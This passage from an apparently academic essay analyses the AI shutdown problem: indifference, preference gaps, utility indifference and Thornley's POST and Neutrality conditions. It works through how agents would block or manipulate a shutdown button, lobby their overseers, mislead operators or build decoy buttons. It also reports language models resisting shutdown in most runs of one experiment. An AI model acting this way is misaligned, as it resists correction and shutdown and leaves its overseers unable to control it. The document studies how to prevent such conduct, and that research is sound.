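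To rule out this explanation, the tester can make a second improvement that the agent also notices, producing *s++*. This option is more than two thresholds above *s*, and *l* is at most one threshold above *s*, so *s++* must be more than one threshold above *l*. In the example, *s++* is worth 12.4, which is 1.9 more than *l*, so the agent prefers *s++*. If an agent reliably takes *s++* over *s+* and *s+* over *s*, but still varies between *s++* and *l*, no single fixed threshold explains its choices.

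The threshold could be wider for unlike options. An agent may easily detect that one short trajectory has an extra coin than another, but find it much harder to weigh that coin against four more steps of running. A hidden ranking with a wide enough threshold for such unlike options would produce the same choices as a preference gap that persists under improvements up to a certain size. I see no way to distinguish the two from the choices alone.

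The agent's own state can also make its comparisons unreliable. Halpern imagines a robot whose sweetness sensor reads in steps of ten grains and makes small errors. To allow for the errors, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one. These reports are intransitive, although the readings are ordinary numbers. A run of sweet cups might also dull the sensor. Halpern recovers transitivity by comparing the robot's perceptions at particular moments and in particular states, rather than cups in general. A tester can remove this source of variation in a software agent by restarting it from the same state before each choice.

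John Broome proposes that the comparison in such cases is vague. On this view, it is not definitely false that one career is better than the other, so we cannot assume that neither is better. Some ways of making "better career" precise favour the accountant and others the clown. This closely resembles the rule that an agent with a set of utility functions ranks two options only if all the functions agree. A vague comparison can therefore lead to the same choices as a gap.

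We can check for vagueness by fixing the standard of comparison exactly and seeing whether the options remain unranked. They can remain unranked, as in Cailloux and Destercke's example of a precise rule applied to precise scores. Ordinary vague terms also have clear cases at both ends. One grain of sand is clearly not a heap, and a million grains clearly are. If an agent still has no preference when *s* has a thousand more coins than *l*, this is hard to explain as uncertainty about where "better" begins.

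Uncertainty about the options' value can explain a missing preference between *s+* and *l* only if the agent does something other than average over the possibilities, for example if it has no definite probabilities or still tries *l* to learn more about it. Suppose *s* is certainly worth 1, while *l* is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. An agent that maximises expected value is indifferent, since both are worth 1 on average. If a coin raises *s* to 1.1, the agent prefers *s+*, even though it still doesn't know what *l* is worth. To check whether uncertainty is the cause, the tester can turn off learning and give the agent full information about both trajectories. If the agent then prefers *s+*, the missing preference was due to uncertainty.

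The hardest case to exclude is an agent whose preferences are complete but not transitive. It might count *l* as exactly as good as both *s* and *s+*, yet prefer *s+* to *s*. Its choices from each pair would match those of an agent with a preference gap. Checking for cycles among its strict preferences helps only a little, because these preferences contain none. If the agent can defer and follows the rule of dominant choice, a tester can tell the two agents apart. Offered *s+* and *l*, the intransitive agent accepts *l* because it counts *l* as at least as good as *s+*, while the agent with a gap defers. Otherwise, the tester has to examine how the agent computes its choices. If it assigns each trajectory a fixed number and chooses the highest, its preferences are transitive.

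### Indifference and indecision in Gerasimou's experiment

Gerasimou's experiment shows how often people's choices fit these patterns. Each of 282 subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four options, drawn from six pairs of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants. They could select as many options from each menu as they liked. Half had to select at least one, and the other half could also pick "I'm not choosing now". After Gerasimou excluded nine people who always deferred or always selected everything, 138 remained in the forced-choice group and 135 in the other.

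The payments gave subjects a reason to select all their favourites and nothing else. At the end, the computer drew one menu at random, and the subject made a final choice from it. Choosing something they had selected earlier earned the gift cards and a full cash payment, while switching reduced the cash. Subjects who had selected the whole menu received one of its options at random, so anyone with a favourite risked missing it, while anyone indifferent between all the options lost nothing. Deferring also carried a small cost.

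For each subject, Gerasimou looked for the model and preferences that fitted the most decisions. The three models were ordinary utility maximisation with a complete ranking, undominated choice (the rule behind Eliaz and Ok's criterion) and dominant choice. He counted a fit as good if at most 10 of the 50 decisions departed from it. Among 100,000 simulated subjects who chose at random, none had fewer than 18 departures.

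| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138) | Could defer (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 64 | 33 |
| Undominated choice, incomplete preferences | 12 | 7 |
| Dominant choice, incomplete preferences | 0 | 38 |
| No good fit | 62 | 57 |

Of the 154 people with a good fit, 110 were indifferent between at least one pair of distinct options. In the published version, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), Gerasimou reports shares close to those in the table, with 33% of all subjects for utility maximisation and 22% for the two incomplete models.

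The evidence for incomplete preferences comes mostly from people who could defer their choice. Of the 57 subjects best fitted by a model of incomplete preferences, 36 showed both indifference and indecision, between different pairs of options. The classification relied on deferral for 30 of these, and only six fitted Eliaz and Ok's criterion. Seven people fitted dominant choice perfectly, but nobody fitted undominated choice perfectly.

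Forced choice may hide preference gaps, since the table shows far fewer people looking like utility maximisers when they could defer. People took longer to defer from larger menus, about 6 seconds with two options and 13 with four, so they seem to have been reading the options rather than deferring out of boredom. When utility maximisation tied with another model, Gerasimou classified the result as utility maximisation, which makes the count of incomplete preferences more conservative.

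Some of the indifference measured in the forced-choice group may be indecision. People who cannot decide may select everything and leave the result to chance, and this group selected whole menus more often (8.5% of the time, against 6.9%). The experiment also did not test sweetening, because no pair of gift cards was simply an improved version of another.

Elias Bouacida also found widespread indifference, in an experiment that paid people a little extra for each additional option they selected. But complete and transitive preferences explained 40% of the choices, and neither incomplete preferences nor preferences with a threshold for noticing differences explained any more. When he let choices depend on the menu, complete preferences explained 96%. The case for incomplete preferences in people therefore depends a good deal on the experiment's design and on which alternative models the researcher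 considers.

### Limited and unlimited gaps

The gap between the clown and accountant careers is limited, meaning that a large enough improvement to either career would create a preference for it. Thornley's POST condition (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) requires an unlimited gap between trajectories of different lengths, so no improvement to one trajectory can create a preference for it over the other.

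Two utility functions can produce a gap of limited size. Both count coins, but one adds 5 if the trajectory is long and the other adds 5 if it is short. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only when the first scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. Then *s* and *l* are unranked as long as their coins differ by fewer than 5. If *s* has one coin, the agent has no preference between *s* and a long trajectory with five coins, but it prefers a long trajectory with six and so has a reason to press the button that delays shutdown. A capable agent in a rich environment may find many opportunities to gain that much by staying on.

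Larger bonuses for length make the gap wider. In a grid with at most ten coins, bonuses of 11 are enough to leave every short trajectory unranked against every long one. But they would not be enough for the same agent in a place with hundreds of coins. The earlier rule with three scores has no such limit, because it scores length separately and no number of coins can make up for a lower length score.

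No finite number of tests can confirm that a gap is unlimited. If an agent still varies between *s* and *l* after a gain of a thousand coins, we know only that the gap extends that far. But a single improvement that creates a reliable preference is enough to show that the agent violates POST. These tests concern trajectories the agent is certain to get, and it might respond differently to an improvement that is only one possible result of a lottery.

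It may seem strange for an agent to have no preference between a short trajectory with one coin and a long one with a billion. Thornley defends such gaps by arguing that a lack of preference that survives improvements is not incoherent, that developers can train agents to have these gaps, and that agents can keep them without pursuing strategies that are worse by their own standards. His evidence that gaps are possible, drawn from human careers, supports limited gaps much better than unlimited ones. The rule with three scores is better evidence for unlimited gaps because its ordering is consistent. The strangeness also arises only when comparing trajectories of different lengths, and the agent can still have ordinary preferences about how many coins it collects before a given shutdown time.

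## Why indifference is a fragile basis for shutdown

One extra coin is enough to end an agent's indifference between *s* and *l*. A designer who relies on indifference therefore needs to know how many pairs of trajectories the agent can be indifferent between, and how it will act when it prefers one trajectory to the other.

### How many pairs can tie

Thornley has a short proof that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is rarely indifferent between short and long trajectories. Suppose the agent prefers one long trajectory, *l+*, to another, *l*. Completeness rules out preference gaps, so if the agent has no preference between a short trajectory *s* and one of these long trajectories, it must be indifferent. Indifference becomes a preference when either option is improved or worsened, so the agent must have a preference between *s* and the other long trajectory.

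1. If the agent is indifferent between *s* and *l*, it prefers *l+* to *s*.
2. If the agent is indifferent between *s* and *l+*, it prefers *s* to *l*.

The agent can therefore be indifferent between *s* and at most one of the two long trajectories. This follows from a single preference between trajectories of the same length, and a useful agent must have many such preferences. Without them, it might as easily pick a long trajectory in which it achieves nothing as one in which it does its job well.

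Suppose an agent earns money for us and can make $1, $2, $3 or $4 in either a short or a long trajectory. The designer gives equal reward for equal money, whatever the trajectory's length. The table shows which trajectory the agent prefers in each pair.

| | Long, $1 | Long, $2 | Long, $3 | Long, $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, $1 | Tie | Long | Long | Long |
| Short, $2 | Short | Tie | Long | Long |
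| Short, $3 | Short | Short | Tie | Long |
| Short, $4 | Short | Short | Short | Tie |

Only four of the 16 pairs tie. The agent prefers to continue in six pairs and to shut down in the other six. The designer can change which pairs tie, but each row and each column can contain at most one tie. For example, a $1 bonus for early shutdown would make the short $1 trajectory tie with the long $2 one, but would leave only three ties. If we count in cents, from $0.01 to $4.00, there are 160,000 pairs and at most 400 ties.

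Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, which gives at most six ties in 36 pairs. He admits that the example is too precise, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts to fewer. An agent that treated $1 and $2 as equal, and $3 and $4 as equal, could have eight ties in the table instead of four, but it would have no reason to earn $4 rather than $3.

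### When a broken tie leads to interference

A preference for carrying on does harm only if the agent acts on it, and interfering with a shutdown button usually costs something. Suppose that carrying on is worth d more to the agent than shutting down, and that it expects to carry on with probability p if it leaves the button alone. Blocking the button raises this probability to p + q but costs c. If we count shutdown as worth 0, the agent's expected values are:

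- leaving the button alone: p × d
- blocking the button: (p + q) × d − c

An agent that maximises expected value therefore blocks the button when q × d > c, or equivalently when d > c/q.

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the threshold is d = 0.2. If continuing becomes better than shutdown by 0.1, the agent leaves the button alone, because blocking it would gain 0.05 and lose 0.1. If continuing becomes better by 10, the agent blocks the button, because it would gain 5 and still lose only 0.1. The same calculation applies in reverse if shutdown becomes better by d.

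A small loss of utility from manipulation can therefore outweigh a small gain from it, so the designer doesn't need an exact tie. Soares and colleagues note that if manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, the utility of shutdown only has to be close to the balancing value, and that it has to be closer as the loss shrinks. In their proof, the agent incurs the loss c only if nobody presses the button, which changes the threshold to (p + q) × c/q. For p = 0.25 and the same q and c, that is 0.15 instead of 0.2.

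Friction helps much less against a capable agent, which can find easier and more reliable ways to interfere. If c falls to 0.01 and q rises to 0.9, the threshold drops to about 0.011. The value of c may even be negative. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI learns a person's goals from what the person does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that such an AI might gain slightly from avoiding the shutdown button, because it could put the button's physical or computational resources to another use. If c is negative, the agent interferes even when d is exactly 0.

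*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a simulated agent that faces this trade-off. The agent runs a factory that can build ten cars in each time step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until the public presses a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of step six. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. In the simulation, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect.

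Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 and below, the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 and above, for an earlier one. It stopped lobbying only at 2, where electric cars after the press earned as much as petrol cars before it. The tested values were half a unit apart, so the range in which the agent doesn't lobby is probably a little wider than a single point. Each round of lobbying meant making one fewer petrol car, worth 2, and moved the press by 0.6 of a time step, which affects about six cars. Ignoring discounting, lobbying stops increasing the agent's total reward once the two rewards differ by less than about a third of a unit.

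Some researchers would welcome a tie that breaks towards shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes agents that aim to shut down, so that an agent that escaped our control would shut down rather than harm people. The main objection is that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein argues that this is not so serious, and that an agent with access to its own off-button would push it. But a shutdown-seeking agent doesn't help a designer who wanted a tie so that the agent would keep working until someone pressed the button.

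### Restoring the tie with a correcting term

An agent that is indifferent between shutdown and continuation when it is designed may not stay that way. Soares and colleagues imagine an indifferent agent that wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by continuing, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent that suffers a loss may instead have a reason to cause shutdown. Holtman points out that if people try to fix this by choosing the value of shutdown when they press the button, the agent can lobby them over that value too.

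*Utility indifference* is a method for recalculating the tie as circumstances change. In Armstrong's original version, a chance event decides whether explosives destroy the AI. He groups all possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, he adds a constant to the utility of every world with the explosion, so that worlds with and without it have the same average utility. If the averages are 8 without the explosion and 1 with it, the constant is 7. If the AI has won the lottery and the average without the explosion is 108, the constant is 107. Armstrong proves that, with these constants added, the AI's decisions before the event don't depend on how likely the explosion is.

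Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement as the chance event, so that its probability stays constant. Otherwise, the correction would also require dividing zero by zero if the AI worked out that survival was impossible.

A human with a shutdown button is harder to handle, because the agent can influence what the human does. Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, then observes whether anyone has pressed the button, then acts again. It has a normal utility function N, which applies if nobody presses the button, and a function S that rewards shutting down. After a press, it receives S plus a correcting term:

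f(a) = E[N if nobody presses, given a] − E[S if someone presses, given a].

The first part gives the agent everything it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. Once someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because its first action has already fixed f(a) and only S is left to maximise. Before that, the agent expects the same total with or without a press, so it will not give up anything to change the probability of one. The method keeps d at 0, so any positive c is enough to deter it.

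### Problems with the correcting term

The agent's expected total is always what it would get if nobody pressed the button, so until someone does, it chooses as if it were certain nobody would. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone will press the button tonight. The agent can do a job worth 5 that it will finish today, or start a week-long job worth 6 if finished and nothing otherwise. It starts the longer job, which could leave a bridge half repaired if the job is a bridge repair.

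For the same reason, the agent won't give up any utility to keep shutdown effective. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could include a feature that stops the machinery safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose leaving this feature out saves 0.01 of normal utility but lowers the utility of shutdown by 1,000. The correcting term makes up for the loss of 1,000 and adds the 0.01, so the agent leaves the feature out.

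A simpler version of utility indifference fails earlier. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a rule that gives the AI a reward equal to what it would expect from continuing, once it reaches a state where the button is on. The AI may still prefer to avoid those states, because the rule equalises expected reward only after it reaches them. A possible remedy is to base the reward on what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown.

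The most surprising problem is that an indifferent agent can gain by having the shutdown button pressed whenever it gets bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent sees the result at the same moment as it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correcting term raises the agent's utility after tails to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

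This agent has found a way to be fully compensated for bad luck. It also has a reason to remove any device that would press the button after heads, or to change the minds of programmers who would shut it down after what it considers good news. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that somebody else presses it. All of this can happen even though the agent would give up nothing just to change the probability of a press.

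### Repairs to utility indifference

Soares and colleagues suggest that the problem with news may be fixable if the correction is based on what would have happened without the press, rather than on what we should expect given that there was none. In rough terms, Holtman's correction takes the actual state of the world at the moment of the press and compares the value of carrying on from there with the value of what the agent will do after the press. That state includes how the coin landed, so after tails the agent gets only what tails was worth and gains nothing by building the arm. With this correction, the factory agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman reports.

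Soares and colleagues consider the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour harder to fix, because compensating the agent for value it destroys is central to the method. Holtman replies that the result comes partly from their model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman instead puts the reward function inside the simulated world. The agent then avoids changes to it that would make its successor act differently, because the successor would earn less under the current reward function.

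A large enough reward can defeat this protection. Holtman measured how large by offering the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its own correcting term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to 5,006. If the penalty is raised further, the agent may divert a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It also becomes easy to extort, because it would give in to even an unconvincing threat to modify that function.

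The correction also doesn't remove a benefit that comes from interfering itself. In another simulation, the agent could press or disable the button, and doing either changed that step's car production. When production fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed the same, it was willing to press the button, disable it or leave it alone. When production rose by 1%, it always pressed or disabled it. Holtman thinks designers can usually make interference disadvantageous enough to deter it, but the result with a 1% increase shows that a restored tie gives little protection by itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It requires that blocking shutdown is always dominated (the agent has a better option) when the human wants shutdown, and that causing shutdown is always dominated when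 the human doesn't want it.

A designer can also break the tie on purpose. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats shutdown as one kind of change to an agent's goal and lets the agent refuse such changes without penalty, so it has no reason to give up reward on a detour to disable a button. For each action, the agent then receives the reward it would have expected if it had taken that action and refused all changes, even if it accepts them. This makes it indifferent between accepting and refusing, so a small bonus for accepting is enough to make it prefer to accept.

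The agent earns this bonus for being willing to accept a change, even if no request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. It also considers only the immediate reward for each action, so it has no reason to survive to collect later rewards. Hudson proves that the method leaves performance unchanged under certain conditions. But the bonus doesn't discourage an action that prevents requests without reducing the agent's reward. Hudson, like Holtman, therefore recommends designing update systems so that disrupting them reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

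### Thornley's theorem on shutdown-influencing states

The threshold applies to agents that maximise expected value. Thornley's First Theorem does not need this assumption to link preferences about shutdown to interference with the button. It concerns a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The actions change only these probabilities, not what the agent can expect if the button is pressed or what it can expect if it isn't.

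The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preferences are menu-independent.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and uses this prediction to evaluate its actions now.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent when probability moves between equally good prospects.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

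Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers its prospects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers its prospects after one. In the proof, each action is a lottery over the same two prospects. In the example, an agent that wants to carry on has a 90% chance of doing so if it tries to prevent a press, against 50% and 10% for the other actions. Since it doesn't care about the attempt itself, the sixth assumption implies that it prefers trying to prevent a press to the other actions.

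Completeness is an assumption of the earlier proof about ties, not an item on the list. That proof implies that a useful agent with complete preferences will often prefer one prospect to the other. Together, the two results suggest that such an agent will often interfere with the button.

In this setting, the agent gives up nothing by interfering (c = 0), so any preference is enough to make it interfere. Thornley's Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere, and one of his examples starts with indifference. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. If it finds 50 facts now, it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for one more step without finding any before shutting down. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer 101 facts in the next step to 50 now. By transitivity, it prefers finding no facts now and 101 in the next step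 to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it is willing to give up 50 facts to stay on. More patient agents would give up more. Trainers could make an agent less patient by discounting its later rewards, but this would also make it less useful.

These theorems don't apply to utility indifference because its correcting term changes with the agent's situation, which violates menu-independence. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

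Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which violates the fourth assumption and in effect adds to c. Thornley doubts that trainers could be confident in such an aversion. An agent that has learned not to physically block the button might still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. The aversion might also be strong enough to prevent interference throughout training but too weak to prevent it when the deployed agent finds an unusually large opportunity.

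### What a shutdown request changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the human's request. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but given its owner's command, it would rather let go. Thorstad thinks the theorem describes only the first kind of preference, which doesn't take a request into account. He adds a step to the model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

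A shutdown request could matter to an agent in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing may lead to a catastrophe, so an agent that wants to avoid catastrophe may come to prefer shutdown. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to disobeying a request, even if it doesn't care about button-pressing in other circumstances. An agent that objects in this way violates Thornley's fourth assumption.

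Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses the theorem to argue that agents pose an existential risk must also show that those agents will be badly confused or largely unconcerned about what people want. He accepts that agents may not always do what we want, but thinks this is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This is a fair objection to the argument for existential risk, but it offers little reassurance about an agent whose only safeguard is indifference between *s* and *l*. The coin-collecting agent learns from a request that a press has become more likely, but the request doesn't change how many coins each trajectory contains, and the agent cares about nothing else. It remains indifferent if *s* and *l* tied before the request, and it still prefers *l* if *l* had an extra coin.

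An agent that cares about catastrophe can respond differently. Suppose carrying on looks better than shutting down by 2, and a shutdown request then raises the agent's estimate of the chance of an outcome worth −1,000 by half a percentage point. This lowers the value of carrying on by 5, so shutting down now looks better by 3. The agent is safer, but only because it shares some of our goals and takes the request as a warning. Any earlier indifference is also gone, because the agent now prefers to shut down.

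Combining this with utility indifference would undo much of the benefit. When a shutdown request makes continuing look worse, indifference's correction term lowers the value of shutdown by the same amount. The agent might choose its actions more carefully, but it would still have no reason to prefer that the shutdown button be pressed.

Some interference also happens before anyone requests a shutdown. An agent that gains from continuing can hide its mistakes so that nobody thinks to ask it to stop. Thorstad includes not preventing requests among the behaviours he wants from an agent. An agent that valued shutdown requests as warnings would have a reason to let people send them, but indifference between shutdown and continuation doesn't provide that reason.

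An aversion to disobedience works like an additional penalty for blocking the button. If the penalty is 1, the agent blocks the button when q × d > c + 1. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the threshold for d rises from 0.2 to 2.2, but an opportunity worth 10 is still enough to make the agent block the button. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which calls balancing an agent's indifference "near-impossible", proposes duties instead of a penalty. The agent would prefer that nobody press the button but would recognise duties to comply and not to interfere. No gain could outweigh these duties, but the agent would still have a motive to look for loopholes, so its designers would have to specify the duties precisely and train the agent to follow them.

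In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad discusses, thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The results support Thorstad's view that a clear request can make a large difference. But developers train these models to follow instructions, so their compliance did not depend on indifference alone, and a few unsolved maths problems are a much smaller temptation than the large opportunities that worry Thornley.

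## What a preference gap would change, and what it would cost

An indifferent agent leaves the shutdown button alone only while shutdown and continuation stay almost equally good. An agent with a large enough preference gap would have no preference between them however unequal they became. Thornley proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind. His condition, POST, has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
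2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

If we add a coin to *s*, the new trajectory, *s+*, is still short, so the second part of POST applies to *s+* and *l* as it did to *s* and *l*. No change that keeps the lengths the same can create a preference between a short trajectory and a long one. The agent that could earn $1 to $4 in either length had a preference in 12 of the 16 short–long pairs under equal reward. Under POST, it has no preference in any of them, but it can still prefer $4 to $3 within each length.

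POST does not specify which trajectories of a given length the agent should prefer. Thornley argues that it would keep even an agent that cares only about making paperclips from resisting shutdown. He also thinks POST is easier to train than an aversion to resisting, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. He offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to make it reliably averse to resisting.

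By itself, POST would be a poor safeguard. An agent with no preference between *s* and *l* sometimes chooses each, so in some runs it presses the button that delays shutdown. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the wider world always chooses between lotteries rather than guaranteed trajectories, because every action leaves some chance of every length. Late shutdown might be 99% likely if the agent resists and 1% likely if it allows shutdown. If the agent gave some length a probability of exactly zero and updated on evidence in the standard way, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept ruinous bets against that length. Safety therefore depends on how the agent ranks lotteries over the same possible lengths.

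### From outcomes to lotteries

A preference gap between outcomes does not determine how an agent should choose between lotteries. Caspar Hare raised this problem in 2010 with a case now known as *opaque sweetening*. In our version, what the agent gets from each of two gambles depends on a fair coin flip, and the plus signs mark an extra coin to collect.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *s* | *l* |
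| Swapped | *l+* | *s+* |

The swapped gamble offers the same chances of a short and a long trajectory as the plain one, with an extra coin in each, which seems a good reason to prefer it. But if the toss comes up heads, the agent gets *l+* instead of *s*, and if it comes up tails, the agent gets *s+* instead of *l*. The agent has no preference between the two outcomes in either case, so it knows in advance that the swapped gamble will not give it an outcome it prefers to the one it would have got from the plain gamble.

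Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, trace the conflict to two principles. *Stochastic Dominance* requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it prefers, so the agent must prefer the swapped gamble. *Statewise Maximality* allows an agent not to prefer a gamble if the outcome is certain not to be one it prefers, so the agent may take either. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance and reject Statewise Maximality.

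One argument for Statewise Maximality is that you can defer to your future self, who will know how the toss came out and will have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives *s+* on heads and *s* on tails, and another gives *s* on heads and *s+* on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though your future self will certainly not be.

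Another argument is that only final outcomes matter, so we should ignore any result of the toss that leaves us without a preference. On this view, one gamble beats another if it does better in some states and never does worse. With three equally likely states, this rule goes in a circle:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *s+* | *l* | *s* |
| B | *s* | *s+* | *l* |
| C | *l* | *s* | *s+* |

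If an agent prefers A to B in state 1, B to C in state 2 and C to A in state 3, and has a preference gap in every other comparison, it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A overall.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking instead at the considerations behind each outcome. In their example, someone has a preference gap between being a lawyer and being a poet, and a coin toss will decide which they become. They can swap which side of the coin leads to which career, and doing so adds a dollar to their pay in either one. The swap leaves the chance of a fulfilling career unchanged and raises expected pay, so it is an improvement. I find this convincing for opaque sweetening, but it doesn't resolve the choices that matter for shutdown, where an action also changes the probability of each trajectory length.

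### Leave and Block

Thornley's main example is an agent that wants paperclips and can either let people shut it down (Leave) or resist (Block). Blocking loses the agent one paperclip and makes late shutdown much more likely. With either action, the agent makes two more paperclips if it isn't shut down early.

| Action | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
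|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips chooses Block, which averages 1.8, over Leave, which averages 1.2. But Leave produces one more paperclip than Block at each trajectory length. Block has the higher average only because it makes the long, more productive trajectory more likely.

Stochastic Dominance favours neither action. The chance of an outcome at least as good as one paperclip with early shutdown is 90% under Leave and 0% under Block. The chance of an outcome at least as good as two paperclips with late shutdown is 10% under Leave and 90% under Block.

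A coherent agent with an unlimited gap may therefore fail to prefer Leave. The earlier rule uses three scores, for coins, length and the negative of length. If paperclips replace coins, Leave has expected scores of (1.2, 0.1, −0.1) and Block has (1.8, 0.9, −0.9). Neither action scores at least as high as the other on all three, so the agent has a preference gap between them and sometimes blocks. It is unsafe even though it satisfies POST and takes the swapped gamble in the opaque sweetening case.

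### From POST to the Neutrality condition

Thornley wants agents to satisfy a further condition, Neutrality, which roughly requires that the agent never give up something it values merely to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More precisely, when two lotteries X and Y give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, the agent must always choose X over Y if it finds X at least as good given each of those lengths and better given at least one. Thornley derives Neutrality from POST in two steps.

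The first step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. The extended condition, POSL (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries), allows a preference between two lotteries only if they are *same-length*, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. A 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with a 90% chance of length 1 and a 10% chance of length 2, but not with a certainty of length 1.

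Thornley derives POSL from POST using three extra conditions. The most disputed is *Negative Dominance*, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is equally likely to pay $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The first job offers more pay and more holiday than the second does on average, so you might prefer it even if you have a preference gap between it and each of the second job's two possible packages.

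The same thing can happen with trajectory lengths. Suppose an agent has two utility functions that count coins, but one adds 5 for each unit of length and the other subtracts 5. The agent can choose a certain trajectory of length 2 with two coins, or an even chance of length 1 or length 3 with one coin each. The first function gives 12 for the certain trajectory and an average of 11 for the gamble, and the second gives −8 and −9. The agent therefore prefers the certain trajectory, even though it has a preference gap between that trajectory and each of the other two. POSL rules this preference out. Thornley thinks developers can train agents to satisfy POSL directly, with the same method as for POST, so the objection may not matter much in practice.

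The argument depends more on its second step, which uses a condition that Thornley calls *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS). Suppose a wheel at an ice cream shop decides which flavour you get, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. The server offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have gaps between them. Under ILPACS, an agent that has no preference between the possible results of a lottery will not accept worse versions of those results to change their probabilities.

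With this condition, the argument for Leave takes four steps:

1. Split each action by length. Leave gives 1 if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late, and Block gives 0 and 2.
2. By POSL, the agent has no preference between Leave's early result and Leave's late result.
3. At each length, the agent prefers Leave's result to Block's.
4. By ILPACS, the agent prefers Leave to Block, whatever the two probabilities of late shutdown are.

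The same steps work for any number of lengths. Most of the safety comes from the final clause of step 4, which does not follow from having preference gaps, as the agent with three scores shows. That agent satisfies POSL in this setting and violates only ILPACS.

Thornley gives two reasons to expect ILPACS in competent agents. If you let the wheel decide on Monday, when you could have picked a flavour yourself, it would be odd to bribe the server on Tuesday, when you can't pick. Training should also discourage such bribes. If a user doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee an agent fetches, an agent that spends the user's money to influence the choice will get less reward. The second reason is better evidence about trained agents, but it concerns cases where the *user* has no preference. Users often care whether an agent finishes its work or shuts down halfway, so training on ordinary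 tasks might reward an agent for spending resources to stay on.

The argument resembles a well-known mistake. Suppose someone offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, you would rather not have paid, but you should still pay if paying prevents the smashing. Thornley replies that the car owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no corresponding preference for late shutdown with two paperclips over early shutdown with one.

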